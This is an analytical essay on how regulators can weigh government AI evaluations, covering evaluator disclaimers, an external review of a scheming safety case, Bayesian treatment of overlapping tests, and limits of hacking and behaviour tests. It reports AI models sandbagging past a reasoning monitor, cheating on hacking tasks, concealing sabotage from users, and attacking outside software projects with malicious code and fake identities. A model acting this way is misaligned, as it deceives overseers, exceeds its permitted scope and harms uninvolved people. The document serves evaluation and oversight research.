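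Goldman was especially hopeful about track records, because a layperson can often check a prediction that she could not have made. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. AISI's expectation about GPT-5.6 can be checked in a similar way. If researchers keep finding similar jailbreaks after release, a layperson has a reason to trust AISI more next time, even if she never learns how the attacks work. Track records are much less useful for claims about catastrophe. Almost any model will go a year without causing one, so an uneventful year is weak evidence that the evaluators were right.

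### A verdict that nobody gave

All of this assumes that the evaluator has given a judgement for the regulator to adopt or weigh. Critics can object that evaluators have given none on the most important question, whether a model is safe. Government evaluators decline to declare models safe, so a developer that appeals to their judgement of safety may be relying on one they never made.

The official documents support the objection. DSIT's 2023 policy paper states that UK AISI's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe". UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) repeats this and describes the institute as "a secondary check", not a regulator. In both joint reports of 2024, the British and American institutes told readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. They called their work a partial assessment at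 one point in time, and said that anyone estimating the risk would need to consider factors they had not tested. In November 2024, UK AISI wrote that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

The objection defeats any argument of the form "AISI tested the model, therefore it is safe". OpenAI did not argue this way in its 2026 system cards, where no government result was the main support for a danger level. The greater danger is probably that readers who see two government bodies named in a system card will assume that officials approved the model, since developers rarely repeat the disclaimers.

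The objection is much weaker when a regulator relies on evaluators only for narrower judgements, such as how many hacking challenges a model solved or whether a jailbreak worked. She can reasonably defer to AISI on those and still decide for herself whether the model is safe enough. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* is consistent with this division of labour, since it describes AISI's findings as helping companies make deployment decisions.

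Relying on an unfavourable finding requires even less from the evaluator. When AISI breaks a safeguard, it has shown that somebody can break it, which counts against the developer's claim whether or not AISI has an opinion on the model as a whole. By contrast, a developer that relies on a reassuring result has to explain why the testers' failure to find a problem means there is no serious problem, and the disclaimers warn against that assumption.

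Two of the disclaimers weaken even modest claims. In the joint reports, the institutes wrote that their comparisons between models were an aid to research and could not provide "a reliable comparison of capabilities". In the Sonnet report, for instance, they had tuned their prompts and tools for the Claude models, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. A developer who argues that a new model is only slightly more capable than an old one relies on this type of comparison. Newer tests may be better designed for it, but the developer would have to show that they are.

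In 2024, AISI stated that it gives feedback to developers without any warranty of accuracy. Taken literally, this covers small findings as well as large ones. It looks like ordinary legal protection, and we can infer little from it about how confident AISI's scientists were in a particular score. Still, a body that certifies lifts or aircraft parts usually stands to lose something if it is wrong. AISI accepts no such liability, so the regulator needs other grounds for trusting it, such as published methods and a good record.

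### Reviewing the argument instead of the model

If evaluators give judgements only on small questions, somebody else has to check whether the answers together support the developer's conclusion. An outside reviewer can do this without testing the model. Few public examples exist for AI, and the most detailed is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

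Google DeepMind had published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

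Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid being swayed by the group. Together they then looked for reasons each step might fail, worked out for themselves how harm could occur, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. Clymer and colleagues had similarly recommended in 2024 that regulators read a "risk case" alongside every safety case, as in a trial.

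Several of the problems the reviewers found were in the wording of the claim. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within the AI laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as research.

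The reviewers also disputed the theory that severe harm requires great stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the normal checks without anyone hiding it.

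The CrowdStrike example is strong, since the estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it only shows how such harm could happen. Google DeepMind could also answer that companies have tightened their checks since these accidents, but the published case did not make that argument and contained only a short analogy with human employees.

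The reviewers' treatment of the test results bears most directly on government reports. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. The results on situational awareness followed the same pattern. The reviewers chose not to put numbers on these judgements, because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. They also noted that nobody had ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

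A second laboratory could have repeated every one of those tests and obtained the same scores without addressing this weakness. But the reviewers could not have discovered that the model was stealthier than Google DeepMind had measured. A regulator therefore needs tests by AISI to provide basic evidence for the argument, and reviews to judge how strongly that evidence supports it.

She also has to take less on trust from a review than from a private test. She can look up the CrowdStrike accident and decide for herself whether it undermines the claim, but she has to take AISI's word for the test score. The reviewers recommend that developers who must keep some evidence secret at least disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

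The main obstacle is time. AISI's lighter tests take one or two weeks, while this review took three months and covered only one round of criticism, without a full reply from the developer. A full-time team would be faster, and one in close contact with the developer could have asked for the missing definitions in the first week. Barrett and colleagues call METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the nearest comparison, but say their own contact with the developer was more limited. For a review to be finished before release, the developer would probably have to share its argument while the model was still in training and add test results as they arrived.

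## How much confidence does a second test add?

In their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns the answer into a change in confidence in the claim.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 0.80 has odds of 0.80 to 0.20, or 4 to 1. When a result comes in, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is in the two cases:

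new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and the regulator gives this claim a probability of 0.80 before she sees any test results. The developer's test finds nothing 95% of the time if the model lacks the ability, and 20% of the time if the model has it.

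The developer runs the test and finds nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 19:1, which is a probability of 0.95.

AISI then runs an equally good test and also finds nothing. If the two tests err independently, the regulator can multiply her odds by 4.75 again, which brings them to about 90 to 1 and raises her confidence to about 0.989. Her doubt, which is the more important figure for a catastrophic risk, falls from 5% to 1.1%.

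A contrary result would have had a much larger effect. If AISI had found the ability, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or one sixteenth, and the regulator's confidence would have dropped from 0.95 to 0.54. It would probably have dropped further in practice, because a tester who can demonstrate a working attack is unlikely to have raised a false alarm.

### When both tests miss the same thing

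Now suppose AISI's test resembles the developer's, so that when the model has the ability and the developer's test misses it, AISI's test also misses it 80% of the time. The second likelihood ratio is then only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and confidence rises from 0.95 to about 0.958.

The table shows how the regulator's final confidence depends on this overlap. In every row, AISI's test finds nothing 95% of the time if the model lacks the ability.

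| Chance that AISI's test misses an ability the developer's test missed | Confidence after two clean results |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.994 |
| 20% (independent tests) | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.973 |
| 80% | 0.958 |
| 95% | 0.950 |
| 100% | 0.948 |

The first row describes a second test that AISI has designed around the weak points of the first test, which can add more confidence than an independent test would. In the last row, confidence falls slightly because a clean second result is certain if the model has the ability but only 95% likely if it does not. The clean result is therefore very weak evidence against the claim that the model lacks the ability.

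A less sensitive test can therefore add more confidence than a more sensitive one. If AISI used a test that misses the ability 40% of the time, independently of the developer's test, two clean results would give a confidence of 0.978, compared with 0.958 for the more sensitive test with the 80% overlap.

The most obvious cause of overlap is that both evaluators use the same tasks. If both rely on one public set of hacking puzzles, and none of the puzzles involves industrial control systems, both will miss a model's ability to attack them. Running many tests can hide this overlap. Google DeepMind used eleven tests of its model's awareness of its own situation, but Barrett and colleagues found that nine were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to detect that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. They did not treat the eleven as independent evidence.

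Prompts and other material from the developer can have a similar effect. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, argues that a separate tester reduces shared mistakes only if the tester does not inherit the builder's understanding of the task, for instance by reading the builder's tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that a person who reads the first verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This is a concern for AISI, whose staff talk with the developer's testers and may see their results. The developer's advice can help AISI find prompts that work, but it can also lead AISI to look where the developer has already looked. AISI could reduce the problem by running its own planned tests before asking for the developer's results.

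Evaluators with similar tools and budgets also share blind spots. If a model needs $5,000 of computing to complete an attack, two evaluators who each stop at $500 will both report that it failed.

The model's behaviour under test is probably the hardest cause of shared error to remove. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms can mislead evaluators who have nothing else in common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

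### Evidence that errors overlap

Engineers have long known that separate teams make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification (described in Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*). The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The later explanation was that some inputs are hard for everyone, so even teams that share nothing tend to fail on them.

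The overlap can be much larger when the parties share an AI model. In an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Some of that overlap may have arisen because one agent handed its work to the other. But even when two agents worked in parallel on models from different vendors, the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher if the other had failed. These agents were doing tasks, not testing models, so the figures are only weak evidence about AISI and a developer. They are more relevant if both use AI to run or score their tests.

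Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of shared failure from reliability engineering. In this model, a common cause sometimes makes every reviewer miss a fault, and otherwise each reviewer catches or misses it independently. The example with the 80% overlap fits this model if, when the ability is present, a common cause makes both tests miss it about 16% of the time, and each test otherwise misses it 5% of the time. More tests of the same kind don't reduce the 16%, so the regulator's confidence could never rise above about 0.962, however many clean results she collected.

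They also give a formula for how many independent auditors a group is equivalent to: n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, no group, however large, is equivalent to more than two independent auditors. The correlation in the example is 0.75, so the two tests are equivalent to about 1.14 independent ones.

A regulator who doesn't know how much two tests' failures overlap can still set limits on the chance that both fail. According to *R-BED* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems, the chance that two controls both fail can be as high as the smaller of their separate failure rates. If each test misses the ability 20% of the time, both might miss it 20% of the time, in which case the second test adds nothing. *R-BED* recommends using such bounds unless somebody has shown that the controls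 fail independently.

### Safety cases with more than one leg

Safety engineers faced the same problem with "multi-legged" arguments, which support one claim with two or more separate lines of reasoning. The safety case for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had two legs, one based on how well the engineers had designed the software and the other on an examination of the finished product. Bloomfield and Littlewood began a formal theory of how much confidence a second leg adds in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), and they set it out again in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004).

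They separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions behind it. In one example, each leg is a statistical test that would justify 90% confidence if its assumptions held, and there is a 10% chance that they do not. If the claim counts as false whenever the assumptions fail, a single leg gives 81% confidence. What a second leg adds depends on how often both sets of assumptions fail together:

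| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81%, no gain |

Confidence can't exceed 90% here, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound legs justify no more confidence than one. They doubt that real legs are independent. If engineers discover that one assumption is false, they have reason to suspect they don't understand the system well, and should trust their other assumptions less.

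The gain can be larger when the second leg is of a different kind. Bloomfield and Littlewood also combine the statistical leg with a mathematical proof that the software contains no faults. The proof is conclusive if its assumptions hold, and they again have a 10% chance of being false. The statistical leg alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. Nobody can offer such a proof for a large AI model, but a developer might combine test results with evidence that it removed the relevant dangerous material from the training data.

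Littlewood and Wright (2007) modeled the same pair more fully in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim is that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run the software thousands of times, and a checker decides whether each output is right. In the other leg, they prove that the program matches its written specification. Either the checker or the specification may be wrong, and an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

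How much a second line of evidence helped depended on the starting beliefs. With some starting beliefs, each line alone left a doubt of 0.12, and both together left only 0.045. With others, adding successful tests to a successful proof raised confidence only from 0.67018 to 0.67025.

In one case that Littlewood and Wright analyzed, a favorable second piece of evidence lowered confidence. Tests with no failures had raised confidence from 0.80 to 0.9996, and a successful proof alone would have raised it from 0.80 to 0.966. But adding the proof to the tests lowered confidence from 0.9996 to 0.967.

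Software may pass a test because it is good or because the specification that the engineers judged it by is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume that any program will pass against a wrong specification, and in this example hardly any program passes against a correct one. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.03% to almost 4%. Software built to a wrong specification is less likely to be reliable. The pass also casts doubt on the checker, which the first leg relied on.

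Suppose AISI reports that an AI model failed all of its hacking tasks, including easy ones that much weaker models solve. The regulator should suspect that the test software is faulty or that the model is holding back. If the developer used the same software, the regulator should also trust the developer's clean result less.

Littlewood and Wright doubted that real experts would hold the beliefs behind their most striking example, and left open how often the effect occurs in practice.

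### The results that the developer leaves out

The calculations so far assume that the regulator would have heard about a bad result. Suppose instead that three outside evaluators test the model independently, each with a test as good as AISI's, and the developer cites one clean result without mentioning the other two tests.

If the developer would do this whenever it had a clean result to cite, the regulator has learned only that at least one of the three tests was clean. That is almost certain if the model lacks the ability. If the model has it, each test finds it 80% of the time, so all three find it 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, and at least one is clean the other 48.8%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.488, or 2.05, instead of 4.75, and her confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.975 instead of 0.989. With ten evaluators the ratio would be only 1.12, because a developer with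 ten tests can nearly always find a clean one.

The regulator could see the same citation in very different cases. If all three results were clean, its confidence that the model lacks the ability should be above 0.999. If the other two evaluators found the ability, that confidence should be about 0.26.

Confidentiality or security rules can also keep a result out of a system card, so a developer that omits one may not intend to mislead anyone. But the evidence is skewed either way if the omitted results are the bad ones. A developer could solve most of the problem by publishing a list of all its outside tests before the results are known, so that readers would notice if a result was missing. Evaluators can skew the evidence in the same way by trying several versions of a test and reporting only one. Kaur recommends that they register their sampling plan and decision criteria in advance.

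### What zero failures can show

Some results are counts, such as no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If something happened in none of n attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ n on its rate.

The rule comes from the chance of n clean attempts in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For large n, it is close to 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 520 prompts, Kaur gives a bound of 0.57%. A bound of 1% requires 299 clean attempts, according to *R-BED*, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. Ten failed attempts at a simulated network attack, as in the imaginary AISI test of the previous section, give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate.

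An attacker can also keep trying. If the success rate per attempt is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule holds only if the attempts are independent, each has the same chance of failure, together they represent real use, including use by attackers, and the scorer notices every failure. Kaur shows how easily attempts can fail to be independent. If the testers wrote their prompts in groups of 25 similar ones, even a correlation of 0.1 within each group reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones. A hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the model's last answer count as a single trial.

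Doubt about these conditions limits how much confidence more testing can add. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate that 4,603 attempts without a failure justify 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A 1% chance that the conditions do not hold raises the remaining doubt from 1% to about 2%. Further attempts without a failure can reduce only the original 1%, not the doubt about the conditions.

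How much a clean run should change the regulator's confidence also depends on which harm rates she is comparing. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean prompts favour a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A skilled attack campaign can be far more informative than a long list of prompts. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign favours the model being acceptable by a factor of 9. At the lower pair of rates, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

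### Are the probabilities invented?

A critic can fairly object that nobody has measured the 20% miss rate or the 80% overlap, and that a calculation with made-up numbers only looks rigorous. Two members of Barrett and colleagues' team weighed the evidence but did not publish numbers. They said the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". Littlewood and Wright, who favour the Bayesian approach, took their own odd results as "a strong warning against a naive trust" in purely numerical analysis.

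Current methods do not fully settle how much confidence a second test adds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed about 99.3% in each of seven components, which they thought would be very hard to justify. They suggested that several diverse arguments for one claim might help, but that depends on how much the doubts about those arguments overlap. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) offers another way to combine confidence but leaves a systematic treatment of dependence for later work.

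Still, a judgement made without explicit numbers usually relies on hidden ones. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that safety claims are rarely certain and that expert judgement will remain part of safety cases. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that assessing risk properly requires a number for confidence. A regulator who calls AISI's result "reassuring" has assumed something about how much it overlaps with the developer's. If she states the overlap as 80%, the developer can dispute the figure and offer evidence for a lower one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also found that producing the estimates can improve a safety case, even when the estimates are hard to defend.

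She often needs only a rough figure. Suppose she thinks that approving a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Under a standard decision rule that Kaur uses, she should approve the model only if the odds that it is safe are at least 50 to 1. The developer's test has brought the odds to 19 to 1. AISI's clean result raises them above 50 to 1 only if AISI's test would miss less than about 36% of what the developer's test missed. She doesn't have to know whether the true figure is 60% or 80%, because either is too high to justify approval.

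Evaluators could also measure some of these numbers. Kaur recommends running a test on a positive control, a model known to have the ability, to find out how often the test detects it. AISI and the developer could run both tests on a set of such models and count how often they miss the same ones. In the example, both tests would miss the same 16% of the models, four times the 4% expected if the tests were independent. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. The measurement would be too optimistic if the new model hides its ability during testing and the reference models do not.

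## What can a government test show about a model, and what can it not?

The calculations in the previous section were for a test that searches for one dangerous ability. Government evaluators also test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, and whether attackers can get past its safeguards. In all of these tests, a result that shows a problem is usually easier to interpret than one that doesn't.

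### One success in ten attempts

AISI gave GPT-5.5 two kinds of hacking test. One was a set of short tasks that each tested a particular skill. The other used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to find and link many steps. The main range had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to OpenAI's April count, GPT-5.5 completed the range in one of ten attempts.

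A single success refutes the claim that the model cannot do this. The nine failures help estimate how often an attacker would succeed. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate. One success in ten is consistent with any true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so the test can't distinguish GPT-5.5's success rate from that of the best model at the time, which had succeeded three times in ten.

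The success is weaker evidence of what the model could do in a real attack. AISI built the range around common weaknesses in company networks, such as unpatched software and reused passwords, but it left out defensive tools. The model also started with access to the network. AISI judged that the result "may indicate" an ability to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same range in seven of ten attempts, and AISI concluded more firmly that the model could carry out such attacks when directed to, according to OpenAI. AISI still warned that real networks are larger and more complicated.

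Shortcuts can inflate a model's test results. In its hacking tests, AISI saw attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples and 15% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI describes a subtler problem with ExploitBench, a public test that gives a model a known flaw in a browser component and asks for a working attack. Astra got full marks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and broke in through that. Astra did break the software, but the test was meant to measure whether it could build an attack from the supplied flaw.

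### What a score on 21 tasks can show

GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% ± 12.9% on AISI's expert-level short tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% ± 19.8%. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in five attempts, so these scores are higher than the single-attempt scores OpenAI also reports.

OpenAI does not give the number of tasks, but the margins of error suggest that there were 21. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, a common formula for the 95% margin is:

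1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n − 1))

If a model solves 19 of 21 tasks, p is 0.905 and the margin is 12.9 points. If it solves 15, p is 0.714 and the margin is 19.8 points. Both results match the card to the last decimal, so GPT-5.5 probably solved 19 tasks and GPT-5.4 probably solved 15. These counts are inferred from the arithmetic, not published.

A gap of four tasks is fairly weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better hacker. In the most favourable case for GPT-5.5, it solved every task GPT-5.4 solved plus four more. If the two models were equally good, GPT-5.5 would still be the one to solve all four of those tasks one time in 16. The task scores alone would not establish that GPT-5.5 is better, but it very likely is, because other results point the same way, including the range that GPT-5.4 never completed.

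The size of the gain is even less certain. Treated as two independent samples, the scores are consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 43. With only 21 tasks, a result of "no significant difference" reflects the small size of the test as much as the models' abilities. A developer therefore couldn't use these scores to show that a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, as developers often want to.

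The scores do support a minimum success rate for GPT-5.5. The Wilson interval puts the model's rate on tasks like these between 71% and 97%. It suits small samples better than the simpler formula, which gives an upper limit above 100% here. The range may not hold for hacking in general, because AISI chose the tasks rather than drawing them at random from everything hackers do.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved nearly all the tasks. Its score of 95.0% ± 9.8% fits 19 of 20 by the same formula, so AISI may have dropped a task since April. Even a much better model could solve only one more task.

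### Why a failure proves less

An inability argument uses a model's failures on tests as evidence that it can't cause serious harm. In AISI's 2024 template, the developer starts with risk models, which describe how the model could lead to such harm, and derives from each one proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act and are safe to run. The developer then specifies the test settings, such as tools and budget, and connects them to the results. If any of these steps is weak, the failures don't support the claim of inability.

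For example, AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on a range that simulated an industrial control system, which the model could not solve. Suppose a developer cited this result to argue that GPT-5.5 cannot attack a power station by itself. The risk model might be a criminal who gives GPT-5.5 a target and leaves it running, and the range would be the proxy task.

The range is simpler than a real plant, which helps the developer because a model that fails on the range will probably fail at a real plant too. A success on the range is less alarming because a real plant would be harder to attack. But the range has only one design and one set of flaws, and a real attacker could look for a different way in.

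The test settings are often the weakest part of the evidence. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks and 100 million on the ranges. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes.) GPT-5.5's failure therefore shows what the model could not do with 100 million tokens, and someone who paid for more might get further. A developer could answer this with a graph showing that progress levels off well short of success as the token budget grows, but AISI found that performance was still rising at its limits.

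Other settings can hide an ability too:

- **Tools.** AISI found that better software around a model consistently raised its scores on cyber tests, according to techUK.
- **Refusals.** On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% if a refusal counts as a wrong answer and 90% if it counts as a right one. The threshold for concern was 80%, so the treatment of refusals decided the outcome.
- **Time.** In OpenAI's own tests, Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser, with up to 64 copies helping it. That version of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester who stopped the first run after a day would have recorded a failure.

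Partial progress can show that a failure was a near miss. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed a second company network, called Doing Life by AISI, which has antivirus software on every machine, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. A pass-or-fail score would give it the same zero as a model that never got past the first step.

A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

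That experiment measured whether Astra can sandbag when told to, not whether it does so unprompted. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop when the model had an incentive to answer wrongly. Still, a developer making an inability argument for a model like Astra can't rely on the fact that no sandbagging was seen. Further training on similar tasks is a better check, because it can often bring out an ability that the model was not using.

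A model's failure on a test also quickly loses its value as evidence. UK AISI says that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built by early December 2026. An inability argument based on a range that no model had beaten in the spring would have needed rewriting before the end of the year.

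### What the model does when nobody asks for harm

A claim about a model's behaviour is usually about frequency, for example that the model rarely sabotages its users' work. One bad run does not refute such a claim. A test supports it only if there are enough runs, the situations resemble real use, and the model behaves as it would outside the test.

AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a research agent, would sabotage AI safety research by doing tasks badly. AISI found no confirmed case of sabotage when nothing in the task prompted it. OpenAI does not report the number of runs, so readers can't work out how high the true rate might be.

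In a second test, AISI placed Sol partway through work where sabotage had already begun, which is a way to study behaviour that is too rare to wait for. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4. In 76% of the runs where Sol continued the sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not mention it to the user. AISI advised caution about the comparison because it could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models.

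AISI described the results as initial evidence against a "strong propensity for explicit and targeted sabotage of AI safety research". This description does not rule out a weak propensity, careless damage, or sabotage of other kinds of work.

Sol behaved worse in AISI's hacking tests, which were meant to measure ability, than in the sabotage tests. In one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. A developer that cited only the sabotage tests would give too favourable a picture of Sol's behaviour. Models may be more likely to misbehave when they are blocked on a hard task than when they are doing ordinary research.

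AISI built its test of Astra around that kind of temptation. Astra's out-of-scope actions included writing malicious code for an outside software project, inventing identities to deceive the project's developers, and making useful contributions first to win their trust. Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Chance can't explain a drop of that size. The 95% interval is roughly 9% to 15% for the 12% rate and 0.05% to 1.4% for the 0.4% rate. The result supports the claim that clear instructions greatly reduce this behaviour in this setting. It doesn't show that 12% of real hacking exercises would end in an attack, because AISI chose the circumstances to provoke one. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean about 40 incidents in 10,000 such tasks.

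Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the attacks either. In a subset of runs that were more likely to lead to attacks, Astra always considered the scope of the exercise in its reasoning, but often went outside that scope anyway. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

A few hundred runs can reveal a tendency that a particular situation brings out, but they will often miss rare behaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or 0.06%. At that rate, a 500-run test would find no cases 73% of the time. AISI could run much larger tests, but it would also need realistic tasks, and the developer has far more of those.

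### When the model may think it is in a simulation

In the Astra test, other language models made up the responses to everything Astra did, and Astra sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation.

If a model suspects that its surroundings are fake, both good and bad test results can be weaker evidence. The model may behave well because it expects testers to be watching, or misbehave because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. AISI raised the second possibility about its own result.

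AISI got some better evidence by accident. In July 2026, models in its hacking tests had real internet access, and some acted against people who had nothing to do with the tests, though nobody was harmed. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

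AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this, as it had in the real incident. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

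This seems right. The charitable reading of a bad result is that the model attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake. That requires the model to be good at telling fake targets from real ones, and in July Mythos 5 got this wrong. Its suspicions may have been better founded in the replications, which were simulations, but the original attack had a real target.

Good behaviour doesn't get the same support, because nothing comparable shows that models behave as well outside tests as in them. Evaluators try to measure this problem by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.2% in the tests for unprompted sabotage and 9% in those for continued sabotage. But a model can suspect a test without saying so. Apollo found that Sol mentioned the possibility in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, and warned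 that Sol might be less aware of tests or might just reveal its awareness less.

The measurements also vary. Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 was 22.1% in OpenAI's April card, 43% in July and 27.7% in September. Different versions, tasks and settings could explain the differences, but a developer can't treat any of the three figures as a fixed property of the model.

One response is to discard the runs in which the model voices suspicion that it is being tested, as OpenAI did with its replayed coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model voiced awareness. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, but suspicion it didn't voice still could, particularly since Astra often writes very little reasoning.

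The July incident also affects tests of ability. AISI had given the models internet access because real attackers have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and had resumed most of its work by October. The new controls are clearly necessary, but if a model now fails because it could not look something up or download a tool, that failure is weaker evidence of what an attacker with an ordinary connection could do with the model.

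### Conclusions the evaluators declined to draw

Evaluators sometimes publish a measurement but decline to draw the conclusion that a reader would naturally draw from it. A developer that cites the measurement must not present it as the evaluators' support for that conclusion.

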